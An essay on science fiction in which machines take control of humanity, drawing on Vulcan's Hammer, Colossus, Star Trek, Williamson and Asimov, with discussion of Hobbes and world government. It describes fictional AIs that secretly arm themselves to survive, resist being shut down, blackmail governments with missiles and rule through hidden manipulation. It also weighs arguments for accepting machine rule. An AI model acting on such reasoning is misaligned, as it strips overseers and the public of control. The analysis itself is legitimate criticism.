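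So Vulcan 3, supposedly the world's absolute ruler, is making policy without knowing that there is a revolt. Dill can't overrule it, but he can affect its decisions by choosing what it knows, which is an odd kind of safeguard. Asimov's Machines detect false data by comparing it with the rest of their data. Dill avoids this kind of detection by leaving things out, which works only as long as nothing else in the data points to what is missing.

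Vulcan 3 works out that somebody is keeping information from it, sees a threat to itself, and secretly builds armed machines. At a meeting of Unity's directors in Geneva, Dill faces a charge of treason for withholding the data and dies in the fight that breaks out. Some directors side with Vulcan 3 and others join the Healers. William Barris, a director who has begun to suspect what Vulcan 3 is doing, escapes to New York, finds the Healers' leader, Father Fields, and plans the attack that destroys the computer and ends Unity's rule.

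The treason charge is probably correct in law. If the nations gave Vulcan 3 absolute power over policy, an official who decides what it may know has taken back some of that power without permission. Dill's secrecy may have saved the Healers for a time, but it was illegal, because the Lisbon Laws left no lawful way to restrain the machine. His deception also gave Vulcan 3 a good reason to distrust the people around it. Honest reports might have made it less suspicious, but if Vulcan 2 was right, it would have used them to kill people.

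Vulcan 2 is a biased witness, because it expected Vulcan 3 to replace it completely and had founded the Healers to bring Vulcan 3 down. People who joined the movement to free the world from a computer were therefore serving another computer's plans. This badly damages the case for the Lisbon Laws. The nations chose machines for their supposed lack of self-interest, and Dill, who was taking advice from one of these computers, gave the schoolchildren the same argument. But Vulcan 2 starts a revolution to avoid becoming obsolete, and Vulcan 3 starts a war to protect itself.

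### Six thousand years of peace

In "The Return of the Archons", an episode of *Star Trek* that NBC broadcast in February 1967, the people of the planet Beta III have lived under a machine for so long that they take it for a man. Captain Kirk and the crew of the starship *Enterprise* go there to look for the *Archon*, a ship that disappeared about a century earlier. They find a town of placid, smiling people who belong to something they call the Body and obey a leader named Landru. Robed Lawgivers keep order, and anyone who resists is made contented through a process called absorption.

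In a line quoted by the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha, a local man called Reger tells Kirk how it began: "There was war... convulsions... the world was destroying itself." Landru was a real leader, an engineer and philosopher who lived six thousand years ago. He thought his people could survive only by returning to a simpler, more peaceful time, so he built a machine to keep them there. The machine took his name and speaks through a projected image of him. It is unknown whether his people agreed to this. Reger describes the change as Landru's own act, which makes it a weaker example of voluntary handover than the Lisbon Laws.

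The ship's science officer, Spock, calls the result a soulless society. Reactor's *The Return of the Archons* quotes him as saying it has "The peace of the factory, the tranquility of the machine." Kirk takes this to mean that a computer is in charge and decides to shut it down. Spock reminds him of the Prime Directive, which forbids his crew to interfere with other civilisations. (Williamson's robots follow a different rule with the same name.) Kirk answers that the rule protects a living, growing culture, which this isn't.

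Kirk and Spock find the machine behind a wall. When they ask it what "the good" is, it answers peace, order and tranquility, according to Reactor. They persuade it that people can't live without creativity and that, by stifling theirs, it has become the evil it must destroy. The machine blows up, and Kirk leaves advisers behind to help the planet govern itself. Eruditorum Press' *You Will Be Assimilated* praises the mystery of the opening but criticizes the episode's grasp of computers.

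### "Happy, and controlled"

"I, Mudd", which followed that November, has no war or treaty in its background. An android called Norman hijacks the *Enterprise* and takes it to a planet where about 200,000 androids look after Harry Mudd, a swindler Kirk has met before. They give Mudd everything he asks for except permission to leave. The androids' makers, who came from another galaxy, died out long ago, leaving them with nobody to serve.

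The androids already serve Mudd and have been studying him. They plan to take the ship, leave the crew behind and offer their services to the rest of humanity. Norman considers people too greedy and corruptible to roam the galaxy freely. When Spock asks how the androids will stop people, Norman answers that they will serve them. He says people will accept eagerly and soon become completely dependent, and the androids will then control their aggressive instincts. Norman promises Kirk that people will be "happy, and controlled". Spock calls the plan eminently practical.

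The crew's reactions suggest he is right. The androids offer the engineer a splendid workshop, the doctor a laboratory and Lieutenant Uhura a body that will stay young and beautiful for thousands of years, and several of the crew are tempted. The plan resembles the humanoids' arrival in Two Rivers, except that the humanoids ask people to sign a form. Norman only needs a great many people to accept help with something. None of them would be deciding to hand over the human race, but together their choices would give the androids control of it. The crew defeat the androids with nonsense and contradictions before the plan spreads beyond the planet.

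### The people who never agreed

The works differ on whether a handover binds people who had no part in it. Klaatu raises no objection to this, though he may well have been born under the arrangement himself. He says "we" gave the robots power over "us", but also that his people have accepted the principle for a long time. In his defence, people are born under laws and treaties too, and a promise not to attack one's neighbours would be worth little if it expired whenever a new generation grew up.

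But people can usually amend a constitution or leave a treaty, though with difficulty. Dick raises this objection in a classroom scene in *Vulcan's Hammer*, where the pupils were born long after 1993 and learn about the Lisbon Laws as history. One girl, Marion Fields, says that the laws "dethroned God". Later she asks to put a question to Dill, and the teacher quickly says that he is in a hurry and the class should let him go. Marion asks anyway whether he feels ashamed to let a machine tell him what to do. Her father leads the Healers, so her opinion may not be entirely her own, but the other children get their opinions from Unity's schools. Dill can explain why the delegates at Lisbon agreed to the laws, but he can't tell Marion how she could reject them.

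In "The Return of the Archons," a machine called Landru has ruled Beta III for six thousand years. The people's contentment isn't evidence of consent, because Landru produces it through absorption. Reger is better evidence, because he is somehow immune to absorption and belongs to the resistance. But he panics when Kirk offers to end Landru's rule. TrekCore's *Guest Characters* describes how he recants and tries to betray the crew to the Lawgivers, and TV Tropes explains that the resisters fear the return of the old wars.

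Reger's fear deserves more attention than Kirk gives it, because Reger, unlike Kirk, will have to live on the planet afterwards. But Reger knows about the wars only through a tradition that the machine has had sixty centuries to shape. The only disorder he has seen is the Festival, a night of riot and assault that begins when the clock strikes six and stops in the morning. The episode never explains why the machine permits it. Someone who had seen people uncontrolled only on that night could easily conclude that they need a ruler. The first reports after the machine's destruction, of some domestic quarrels and a couple of fist fights, are encouraging but cover only a few days.

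Kirk decides for everyone on Beta III, much as Landru did. He has a strong reason to act quickly, because the machine is dragging his ship out of orbit and has ordered his death. Unlike Landru, the advisers he leaves behind can go if people ask them to.

### The founders' purpose

Kirk argues that the machine has Landru's knowledge without his wisdom. He thinks the founder wanted his people to live well, and that the machine kept only the words "peace" and "tranquility". He may be right, but nobody in the episode can know. The founder wanted to return people to a quiet, simple life without hatred or conflict, and apart from the Festival that is roughly what they have. He might have been pleased with the town. Memory Beta summarizes a comic-book version in which Landru was a tyrant and his machine carries on the tyranny. In that version the machine does what its founder intended, and Kirk's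 decision is much easier.

The robots in *The Day the Earth Stood Still* have a very narrow task: they act only against aggressors. Klaatu's planets seem to have thought that if the rule was simple enough, following it literally would always serve its purpose. This is a reasonable design, and it probably explains why the planets have kept their freedom in other matters. But even a narrow rule needs interpretation. If a colony rose against a cruel government, or a planet struck first at a neighbour that was about to attack it, the robots would have to decide which side was the aggressor. The film doesn't include a case like this, so the audience has only Klaatu's word that the system works.

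The Lisbon Laws are much broader, and Vulcan 3 hardly has to twist them. The delegates gave it absolute power over policy to end wars between nations, but they evidently didn't say what it should do about people who rejected the arrangement. Vulcan 3 treats the Healers as an enemy and fights them, which a human government facing a revolution would probably do too. Vulcan 2, built for the same kind of work, also breaks the peace by organising the revolution, because it decides that its successor must be removed.

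Norman's androids can no longer consult their makers, who are gone. The androids still serve, as they were built to, but their makers presumably never asked them to judge whether the people they served deserved to be free. The androids began making that judgment after watching Harry Mudd.

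## What do the machines offer, and can people refuse?

Klaatu and Colossus both tell the Earth, "Your choice is simple." *My favorite farewell speech* (2013) transcribes Klaatu's address, where the line comes near the end, and *Overview — Colossus* (2019) prints the full text of the computer's broadcast, which closes with it. The choice is harder for the people who have to make it, because anyone who refuses is also deciding for other people. A missile kills the obedient along with the disobedient, and in the novel Colossus destroys Los Angeles because technicians elsewhere have tampered with a warhead.

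The other bargains are hard to refuse for different reasons.

| Type | What the machine promises | What people give up | Penalty for refusal | Did anyone consent? | Can it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum (Colossus; Klaatu's terms for the Earth) | Peace; Colossus adds an end to famine and disease | Colossus takes all authority; Klaatu wants an end to aggression | Death, including for bystanders | Only under threat | No |
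| Guardianship (the humanoids) | Safety, comfort and happiness | Work, risk, privacy and sometimes their own minds | Drugs or brain surgery | Some people accept a trial or sign a form, but nobody may withdraw | No; even the inventor cannot change the rule |
| Concealed control (Asimov's Machines; Dick's leadys) | Prosperity, or help in winning a war | The truth, and a say in the future | A lost job or a sealed exit | People accept advisers or soldiers, not rulers | The leadys plan to stop; the Machines announce no such plan |
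| Voluntary handover (Klaatu's planets; the Lisbon Laws) | Security, or impartial government | The power to make war, or control of national policy | Destruction of the aggressor, or war on rebels | The founders did, but their descendants had no say | Not by any lawful means |

The humanoids treat refusal as a symptom of illness and cure it, while Asimov's Machines expect refusal and adjust for it in advance. Landru's rule fits partly in two rows of the table, because it works as guardianship but may have begun as a handover of power.

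The more the machines promise, the more freedom people tend to give up. Klaatu's planets get protection from attack and give up attacking others. The humanoids promise happiness and end up controlling almost everything.

### The case for submitting

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the best-known argument for this kind of exchange in *Leviathan* (1651), soon after a civil war. He concluded that people ought to submit to a ruler with undivided and unlimited power, a conclusion that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* calls "astonishing".

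Hobbes starts from people who have no government. They may all prefer peace, but each has to rely on his own strength because nobody can be sure of the others. Promising not to fight doesn't help, because whoever keeps the promise first puts himself at the mercy of someone who may not keep it at all. As Hobbes writes in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth* (Standard Ebooks), "covenants, without the sword, are but words". The American and Soviet governments had this problem in 1946, when each wanted the other to take the first irreversible step.

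In Hobbes's solution, people promise one another to give up their right to govern themselves to one man or assembly, on condition that the others do the same. The ruler then has enough power to frighten them all into keeping the peace. A temporary commander isn't enough, because people who unite for one war fight each other again after it. Nor can anyone limit the ruler's power, since whoever was strong enough to do that would be the real ruler.

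That last step is a serious argument against fitting Colossus with an off switch. If the President holds the switch, the President controls the missiles of both countries, and the Soviet Union is again under threat from the United States. A machine also seems to lack some of the faults that Hobbes thinks make government necessary. He says that people, unlike bees and ants, need a ruler to live together peacefully because they compete for honour and many think they could govern better than whoever is in charge. Colossus tells people that all they will lose is "the emotion of pride", and Hobbes might have thought this a small loss.

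Hobbes saw that states live much as people without a government would, with armed frontiers and cannons pointed at their neighbours. But according to *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, he never proposed a ruler for the whole world, and later theorists extended his argument to states. The bomb made this extension more attractive. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, two American thinkers known to be sceptical of grand schemes for peace, both concluded around 1960 that nuclear weapons made a world state logically necessary. Enough writers had since made this argument that *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987) named it the "Nuclear World Government Argument".

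### Promises made under fear

By Hobbes's reasoning, people who agree to obey Colossus owe it obedience, even though it gets their agreement by threatening to kill them. In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, another chapter of *Leviathan*, he says that a man who promises his enemy a ransom has to pay it if there is no law above the two sides. A weak prince who makes a bad peace out of fear has to keep it too, unless a new reason for fear arises.

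In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, the chapter on conquest, Hobbes argues that people submit to a ruler out of fear, either of one another when they choose him or of the ruler himself when he conquers them. If fear cancelled promises, nobody would owe obedience to any government. He gives the conqueror the same rights as the chosen ruler.

Modern courts generally won't enforce a contract signed at gunpoint. But courts rely on a state to enforce their rulings, and no court has power over Colossus. Many readers find Hobbes's answer repellent, but they then need another account of why the many governments that began in conquest have any claim on their citizens.

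The comparison also fails on Hobbes's own terms. He says that victory creates a duty to obey only if the loser submits and the victor trusts him with the liberty of his body. A captive in chains or in prison owes nothing and may escape, or even kill his captor. Forbin, with cameras on him day and night, is much closer to this captive than to a subject. Most other people go on living as before, and since Hobbes allows silence or conduct to count as a sign of agreement, they might owe obedience under his theory while Forbin remains free to plot.

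Hobbes also says that nobody can give up the right to resist death, wounds or imprisonment, because people submit to a ruler to stay alive. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, even a justly condemned man may fight his executioners, and a subject may disobey an order to go without food or medicine. So the programmers shot on Colossus's orders were entitled to resist, as is anyone the humanoids take away for surgery. But this isn't a general right to rebel. Hobbes forbids a subject to resist the ruler on someone else's behalf, though people who have already rebelled and expect to die for it may defend one another until the ruler offers a pardon.

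His theory doesn't support concealed control. A covenant needs acceptance on both sides, which is why he says people can't make one with animals. Asimov's Machines could understand an agreement, but the people in the story think the Machines are advisers, so they can't knowingly submit to them as rulers.

Hobbes says that subjects owe obedience only while the ruler can protect them, and he expects every government to fall eventually, through foreign war or quarrels at home. A bad king also grows old and dies. But Colossus is inside a mountain with its own reactor, so its protection, and the duty to obey it, might never end.

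### A risk that adds up

Simple arithmetic can make submission tempting. The figures here are an illustration, not an estimate of the real danger. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war is 1% in any year, and that one year's luck doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through one year without a war is 0.99, and the chance of getting through fifty is 0.99 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 0.605. The chance of at least one war is whatever remains:

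1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395, or 39.5%

If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the result is much lower:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%

On the first figure, a twenty-year-old has nearly a two in five chance of seeing a nuclear war by the age of seventy. If such a war killed a billion people, the average loss over the fifty years would be about 395 million lives, or about 49 million on the second figure. Colossus says it has killed thousands of people, far fewer than either number. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, an interface design writer's essay on the film, runs a similar calculation with past wars, which it says have killed between 150 million and a billion people. It says sacrificing a million people to save a billion would be "a fantastic rate of return" for a machine that thinks in numbers.

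The sum is correct, but it leaves out most of what people would need to know before accepting. It compares deaths that have happened with deaths that might, and it counts the machine's killings as if they were over. Colossus calls the killings a lesson it need not repeat, which is true only if nobody disobeys again. The sum should also include the harm done by keeping order for fifty years.

The sum also assumes that the machine's rule carries no risk of its own. If Colossus had a 1% chance each year of making some ruinous mistake, people would still face a 39.5% chance of disaster over fifty years, and they could no longer do anything to reduce it. While people govern themselves, the yearly risk can fall. If it started at 1% and halved every ten years, through treaties or better warning systems, the fifty-year total would be about 17.7%. The risk could also rise, but someone who accepts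 a permanent ruler because of today's risk assumes that people would never have reduced it much.

Nobody can enforce the machine's side of the bargain either. People have to obey first, and Colossus promises to cure famine and disease later. Hobbes warned that when no power stands above both sides, whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". The humanoids do keep their promise, but this leaves Underhill with nothing to do except sit with folded hands.

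The essay on Colossus points out that the Cold War ended without a machine dictator, thanks to diplomacy, public pressure and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be false. It concludes that Colossus's measures were unnecessary. But surviving the Cold War is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it doesn't show that the danger was small. Even with a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, the chance of getting through fifty years without one would be about 60%.

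### "You will come to defend me"

Colossus tells the world that people will defend it out of self-interest, and it tells Forbin that he will come to love it. In his comic series *Evil AI @ The Movies*, the AI researcher Pynadath (2007) treats both predictions as addressed to the world. He calls the prediction of love "a bit optimistic" and expects most people to answer as Forbin does, but he sees some logic in the argument from self-interest. Jones's first sequel supports the machine's view.

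Suppose the prediction comes true. People sometimes accept later approval as a justification. The essay on Colossus gives the example of somebody who snatches a toddler back from a busy road. The child cries and didn't consent, but nobody thinks the rescuer did wrong, and the child will probably approve one day. The essay suggests that Colossus may see the threat of war in the same way.

The toddler's later approval is worth something because the child grows up and can judge the rescue independently, when the parents' authority has mostly ended. The leadys, and Colossus by the end of the third novel, expect people to grow up too, which makes their claim to be guardians a little more believable than that of the humanoids, who never expect it.

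Approval is evidence of good rule only if people would be less likely to approve of bad rule. For example, if a free person would approve of a good ruler nine times in ten and a bad one twice in ten, her approval multiplies the odds that the ruler is good by four and a half. After the humanoids' surgery, she would approve of either ruler every time, so her approval leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true of Ruth Forester's contentment on the drug and the smiles of the townspeople of Beta III.

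Fear has nearly the same effect on what people say in public. They may think something else, but they have few places to say it when a ruler listens everywhere.

Dependence is a harder case because the approval can be sincere. If Norman's androids had carried out their plan, people who had forgotten how to run a farm or a hospital would have had excellent reasons to keep the androids. Those reasons would come from the great harm of losing the androids, and wouldn't show that accepting them had been wise, since people can come to depend on a bad arrangement as easily as on a good one. Self-interest as Colossus describes it has the same problem. Someone whose family lives in a city under Colossus's missiles has a strong interest in defending Colossus, whether it governs well or badly.

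Some later approval would matter. A historian born under Colossus might read honest accounts of the years before it, argue about them with people who disagreed, and conclude that her grandparents were lucky to lose. She would need free access to the records and no fear of the cameras. Even then, she could speak only for herself. A survey taken fifty years later would leave out the people killed in Los Angeles.

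### Peace or self-government

The best defence of the machines is that people who refuse them to keep their independence also keep everyone else exposed to the risk of war. A nuclear war would also end self-government for the people it killed, and probably for many survivors. If the yearly risk of war really were 1%, anyone who valued freedom above everything else would be risking other people's lives to keep it.

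In *Of the People, for the People, by the Robots*, an essay from the American election year of 2016, Sims finds in Asimov the view that a world without war is worth any sacrifice, even people's ability to govern themselves. He writes that it might have seemed that way soon after Hiroshima. He thinks Asimov wanted honest, incorruptible rulers and cared less whether they were human. Nobody in Asimov's story tells citizens that they are ceding control to the Machines, so Sims isn't quite right to say that they cede it quite easily. The story is therefore poor evidence that people would choose this bargain if they understood it.

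Sims finds the objection in *Vulcan's Hammer*. Dick mistrusted any system he couldn't challenge, and Sims thinks most Americans would side with him and regard "robotic paternalism itself" as a form of harm. On this view, the freedom to question and remove authority is what matters, so an elected computer would still be undemocratic if people couldn't vote it out. Sims remains undecided.

The objection to machine rule can apply even if people govern badly, because someone who chooses a dangerous job or a foolish president has done something that a wise guardian can't do for her. But anyone who raises it still has to explain why her choice should count for more than the life of a neighbour who would have chosen differently, and appealing to freedom alone isn't enough.

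Philosophers had similar worries about world government long before computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* lists Hobbes, Rousseau and Immanuel Kant as sceptics. Kant warned that laws lose their force as a government spreads over more territory, and that a "soulless despotism" then collapses into anarchy. Scholars disagree about what he objected to. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* discusses Pauline Kleingeld's view that he opposed only creating a world state by violence, and replies that violent origins don't by themselves make a state despotic, since Kant conceded that civil society usually began that way. On Kleingeld's reading, the warning applies to Colossus but not to Klaatu's planets, though it applies to both if the danger lies in the size of the state. A computer with instant communications might prevent the collapse into anarchy, but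 the despotism would then last longer.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people under a world government can't emigrate. Sledge spends nearly fifty years fleeing from planet to planet and runs out of places to go. People who would never have moved also lose something, because if every country has the same ruler, nobody can look across a border to see whether life is better without that ruler, or whether peace would have lasted anyway.

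These objections are stronger against some bargains than others. A machine that only stopped armies from crossing borders would leave people in control of most of their lives. The essay on Colossus proposes two safeguards, a panic button and a machine that explains its reasons. Colossus could easily explain its reasons, and its failure to do so before it starts killing is hard to excuse. The panic button is more difficult, because Washington and Moscow would first have to agree on who could press it.

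## How do the stories explain the loss of human control?

People in these stories usually lose control for several reasons at once. Some come from the machine, but more come from things people did earlier, often years before it gave anyone an order.

When the makers give machines power that can't be taken back, the loss of control is entirely the makers' doing. Sledge guarded the humanoids so carefully against misuse that he couldn't correct his own mistake.

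Makers also underestimate their machines. In *Vulcan's Hammer*, Jason Dill keeps the Healers out of the data he gives Vulcan 3, but the computer works out from general principles of history that a conflict must be developing, an ability its makers could have looked harder for. Kanjing He's *AI panopticon surveillance and dystopian worldmaking in Philip K. Dick's Vulcan's Hammer* (2025) quotes the passage in which Dill starts to sweat because he is facing a mind greater than any group of people's.

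Colossus and Guardian can communicate in a way nobody can follow only because they ask for a line between them and people install it. According to EBSCO's summary of the novel, Forbin's team then tries and fails to stop or slow the two computers as they link up.

When Colossus threatens Moscow with missiles, Soviet agents shoot one of their own scientists. The machine decides to make the threat, but people built the missiles and put them under its command.

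Vulcan 3 builds "hammers", mobile units that first collect information for it and later carry weapons. Of the causes of lost control described here, this comes closest to starting with the machine, although Vulcan 3 probably wouldn't have needed spies if Dill had told it the truth.

People in these stories can become dependent on machines without ever deciding to. Ching Hso-lin, who runs the East in "The Evitable Conflict", calls his job a sinecure, and he would presumably have to learn it if the Machine stopped. Stories about people who rely too much on computers, or lose their place to them, were already quite common by the 1930s, according to Franklin's *Computers in Fiction*. Franklin mentions three by John W. Campbell, who later bought Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." for *Astounding*. In E. M. Forster's earlier "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in underground cells and get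 even their health care from a machine, and their civilization ends when it breaks down. Williamson's story has no survivors walking out into the fresh air, because the humanoids never break down.

Colossus needs both its missiles and its unexpected intelligence to rule the world. Without the missiles it could only give advice, and if it were no more intelligent than expected, it would be the deterrent that the President ordered, dangerous mainly if it made a mistake. The Americans did not foresee its intelligence, but they knew about the missiles and could have kept control of them. Asimov's Machines have no weapons, so their control has to come entirely from their ability and people's dependence on them.

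Ower's *Manacle-Forged Minds* gives more weight to complexity. The essay is about two computers, neither of which tries to keep the peace: HAL in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* and AM in a story by Harlan Ellison. In Ower's reading of Clarke, electronics has become so complex that nobody can guarantee it will stay under human control. But people also contribute a good deal to HAL's breakdown. The government orders HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from two of the crew, and HAL's designers never tell it that they can switch it back on after a disconnection.

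### Theft, abdication, dependence and relief

Summaries of *Colossus* tend to present the loss of human control as theft by the machine. In Ruined Chapel's *Movie Review* (2022), for example, the computer "begins blackmailing the superpowers" once it has their missiles. That is accurate, but it leaves out the earlier part of the story.

Jones starts earlier, with a President who is glad to be rid of the decision. This is abdication, in which leaders hand over a responsibility because they no longer want it. According to Scalar's essay on the film, its president looks a lot like John F. Kennedy and seems "bizarrely complacent" about the computer. The President orders the handover himself, so control is not stolen from him, though it may be stolen from everyone else.

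Slow dependence involves neither a thief nor a leader. Underhill's customers each want less housework, and the humanoids end up with the town.

Relief is the hardest explanation to argue with, because people who feel it don't think they have lost anything. Madame Szegeczowska, who runs Europe in Asimov's story, finds the Machine restful after so many wars. Her relief resembles the President's, but she is relieved of a danger to herself and other people rather than of a duty to them.

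*Vulcan's Hammer* contains all four explanations. The schoolteacher presents the Lisbon Laws as a relief. Marion Fields accuses Dill of abdication when she asks whether he is ashamed. By then officials have run the world on computer policy for thirty-six years, and Kanjing He notes that the school teaches the history of the computers instead of human history. Barris treats the loss of control as theft when he tells Dill that Vulcan 3 "is taking over".

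Kanjing He mostly agrees with Barris. The article centers on a "paradox of creation", in which people build Vulcan 3 to improve the world, but it takes over, despises them and begins making machines of its own. The article describes the computer as moving beyond its advisory role and "seizing leadership over humanity". But the passage quoted to support this is the agreement that gave the computers absolute power, which shows people handing over control. The argument is better supported by what Vulcan 3 does later, when it destroys Vulcan 2 and sends out the hammers, since the delegates at Lisbon can hardly have had either act in mind.

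The article attributes the takeover to a desire for power, which it treats as a human trait that the machine has acquired. It also quotes a more modest explanation from Vulcan 2, which expected its successor to develop something like a living thing's drive to survive. The difference bears on whether Dill's deception made things worse, because a machine that wanted only to survive might have left people alone if nobody had threatened it, while one that wanted power would not have.

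### Who is looking

The scientist usually sees the loss of control as a theft. Weidenbaum (2020), in *KLAATU YOU (41)*, describes Forbin walking alone among his computers at the start of the *Colossus* film, with the gleam of a new parent in his eye. Scalar's essay likewise suggests that the two computers are rebelling against their "parents". Seeing Forbin as a father makes the takeover look like a gifted child's ingratitude, and makes it easy to forget the President's part in it. Kirkus Reviews also saw the novel from Forbin's position, and described man as a slave to the "chatter of the teletype", though very few people in the novel ever see the teletype.

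A householder such as Underhill sees people lose control by coming to depend on the machines. He attends no meetings and reads no treaties, and he experiences the conquest of his planet as two terrible days in the android business. Because he knows the people who give in, the reader learns their reasons, most of which are good. He learns about the war on Wing IV only because its last important survivor happens to be renting the room over his garage.

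Abdication is clearest in the stories about officials, because they have power to give up. The World Dick Made's discussion of *Vulcan's Hammer* compares Dill to a high priest, since he alone may speak to Vulcan 3. Dill knows how much the government has handed over and how badly the arrangement works, but he still defends it to schoolchildren. Holding office doesn't determine how a character sees the loss of control, though. Asimov's regional heads are contented, while Byerley, who reads their reports, is horrified.

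Klaatu and Kirk are both visitors who were not present when the machines took control, and neither can say what the people of that time thought they were doing. Klaatu comes from a society that has long lived under robots, and he describes the arrangement approvingly. Kirk comes to Beta III from outside and sees people whom a machine has deprived of lives of their own.

*Colossus* would be a different story if Jones had told it from the point of view of a farmer in Kansas. In the film, the governments cover up the first explosions, so she would know nothing until the broadcast. That evening she would learn that a computer had taken over the world and that it would not allow another war. She might well be frightened, but she might also be less troubled than Forbin.

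### Cold War politics or bad science

Scholars disagree about whether such stories describe anything real. In *The Closed World*, Edwards (1996) connects them with American military policy. He argues in the opening chapter, *We Defend Every Place*, that computers made much of Cold War strategy possible and that strategy also shaped the computers, including their design. His essay *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* adds that the new machines created new places where authority could be held.

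Edwards uses "closed world" to mean a scene of conflict with no way out, where everything anybody does refers back to one central struggle. He took the term from Sherman Hawkins's criticism of Shakespeare, in which the typical closed world is a besieged castle or city. During the Cold War, the closed world was the whole planet. Nuclear war would be too fast and too large for people to make decisions as it unfolded, so the armed forces came to rely on automated plans drawn up in advance. On this account, governments had begun to give up control as a matter of policy, and a novelist only had to take the policy one step further. Edwards mentions Colossus in passing as one of fiction's "disembodied, panoptic AIs", which have no bodies and see everything.

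"Panoptic" comes from the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one inspector could watch every cell. Kanjing He applies the idea to Vulcan 3, but calls it a covert inspector. Bentham's prisoners behave because they know somebody may be watching, and Forbin is in much the same position with his cameras. But people who don't know about Vulcan 3's hammers have no reason to behave differently. Vulcan 3 can learn who its enemies are by spying on them, but the spying can't frighten anyone into obedience until they find out about it.

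The opposite of a closed world is the "green world", which the critic Northrop Frye found in plays such as *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. People go into a forest, ordinary rules stop working, and a community comes back together. Edwards makes little use of this contrast, but it fits Dick's "The Defenders" well because the characters climb out of a closed world into a green one. But the robots have arranged the valley and locked the door behind the characters.

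Patricia Warrick's *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980) is much more critical of stories about frightening computers. Warrick studied 225 stories and novels written between 1930 and 1977 and sorted their worlds into three kinds of system. Isolated systems contain one or two characters and a single problem. Closed systems are rigid societies, mostly dystopias, and open systems change as people explore and learn. She preferred open systems, where people and machines can get along.

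She called much of the fiction written after the Second World War "reactionary in its attitude towards computers and artificial intelligence", as quoted in Dagmar Barnouw's review, *Science and Science Fiction*. She thought many of the writers knew too little about computing and lagged behind it when they should have been looking ahead. The publisher's description, reprinted in xirdalium's *cybernetic science fiction*, also says her book condemns pessimism and poor science. She also gave a good explanation of why these machines disturb people. People built them and so ought to be able to understand them, and it is particularly frustrating when they can't.

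Warrick considered Asimov and Dick the two giants among the American writers, but Barnouw finds both choices odd by Warrick's own standards. Asimov knew his science, but Barnouw thinks he was simplistic about its effect on people and never asked how humans and machines could co-operate. Dick often had little interest in the technology and used robots as a metaphor for personal relations and freedom. Barnouw's objection seems fair. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* is very gloomy about computers until its last chapters, and it contains no more real computing than *Colossus*.

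Warrick considers a closed fictional world largely a failure of imagination, but Edwards uses "closed" to describe the world Americans and Russians actually lived in, which means a claustrophobic story might be accurate. Each is right about part of *Colossus*. Jones knew very little about how a computer could get from multiplication tables to unknown mathematics, and nothing in the computing of 1966 would have helped him, but he understood why a president might want a machine to take over his worst decision.

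Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, are less concerned with any one period. They surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| A much longer life | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfil one's desires | People becoming redundant to each other |
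| Power over others | Machines turning against people |

"Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality" pairs each hope for AI with a parallel fear, and control connects the two. The paper allows that such ideas may be "quite detached from the reality of the technology", which Warrick would have accepted, but argues that they can still influence how people develop, use and regulate AI.

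Several of these stories fit the scheme closely. The United States builds Colossus to gain power over an enemy, and the machine turns on its makers. The humanoids do away with work and leave Underhill with nothing to do. Norman's androids offer Lieutenant Uhura an artificial body, which matches the first hope in the table and perhaps the first fear as well.

Peace isn't among the scheme's four hopes. The delegates at Lisbon wanted a world in which nobody had power over others, and they thought a machine could provide it. Klaatu's planets fit the scheme even less well, because Klaatu says they got what they hoped for by giving up control. A peace-enforcing machine makes people doubt whether they ought to have control, and a scheme that ties hope to keeping control has no obvious place for that doubt.

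### Why some rebellions work

People in these stories try almost everything to get control back, with mixed results.

| Rebels | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbin's group, *Colossus* | Secretly disabling the warheads | Colossus finds out and kills thousands |
| Cleo and Blake, *The Fall of Colossus* | Wiping its memory with Martian help | It works, and the Martians invade |
| Sledge, "With Folded Hands ..." | A beam aimed at the central brain | It fails, and the humanoids operate on him |
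| The manufacturers, "Watchbird" | New machines to hunt the old ones | The new machines find other prey |
| Kirk and Spock, "The Return of the Archons" | Argument | Landru destroys itself |
| Kirk's crew, "I, Mudd" | Nonsense and contradictions | The androids stop |
| Barris and the Healers, *Vulcan's Hammer* | An armed attack | A bomb destroys Vulcan 3 |

Barris's attack succeeds partly because of where Vulcan 3 is and what it can do. Vulcan 3 is on the lowest level of a fortress at a location the rebels know. They plan to attack with three fast cruisers and a hundred experts, and expect to win or lose in the first ten minutes. Father Fields says they need only speed, not luck. Vulcan 3 defends itself with an enormous swarm of hammers, but these mainly endanger the attackers. The location of Colossus is also known, but anyone who attacks it has to consider the danger to Los Angeles.

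The plot also makes things easier for Barris. Kanjing He observes that Dick skips over how Barris collects the cruisers and the hundred experts, and explains this as a way to speed up the story. The omission also lets Dick avoid explaining how a wanted man could raise a small army without Vulcan 3 stopping him. Much of Jones's *Colossus* deals with the same sort of problem, and his rebels lose.

Kirk can defeat Landru by argument only because the machine has a kind of conscience. Colossus has already considered the people it kills and decided that their deaths are worth it, so Forbin has no objection to raise that it hasn't taken into account.

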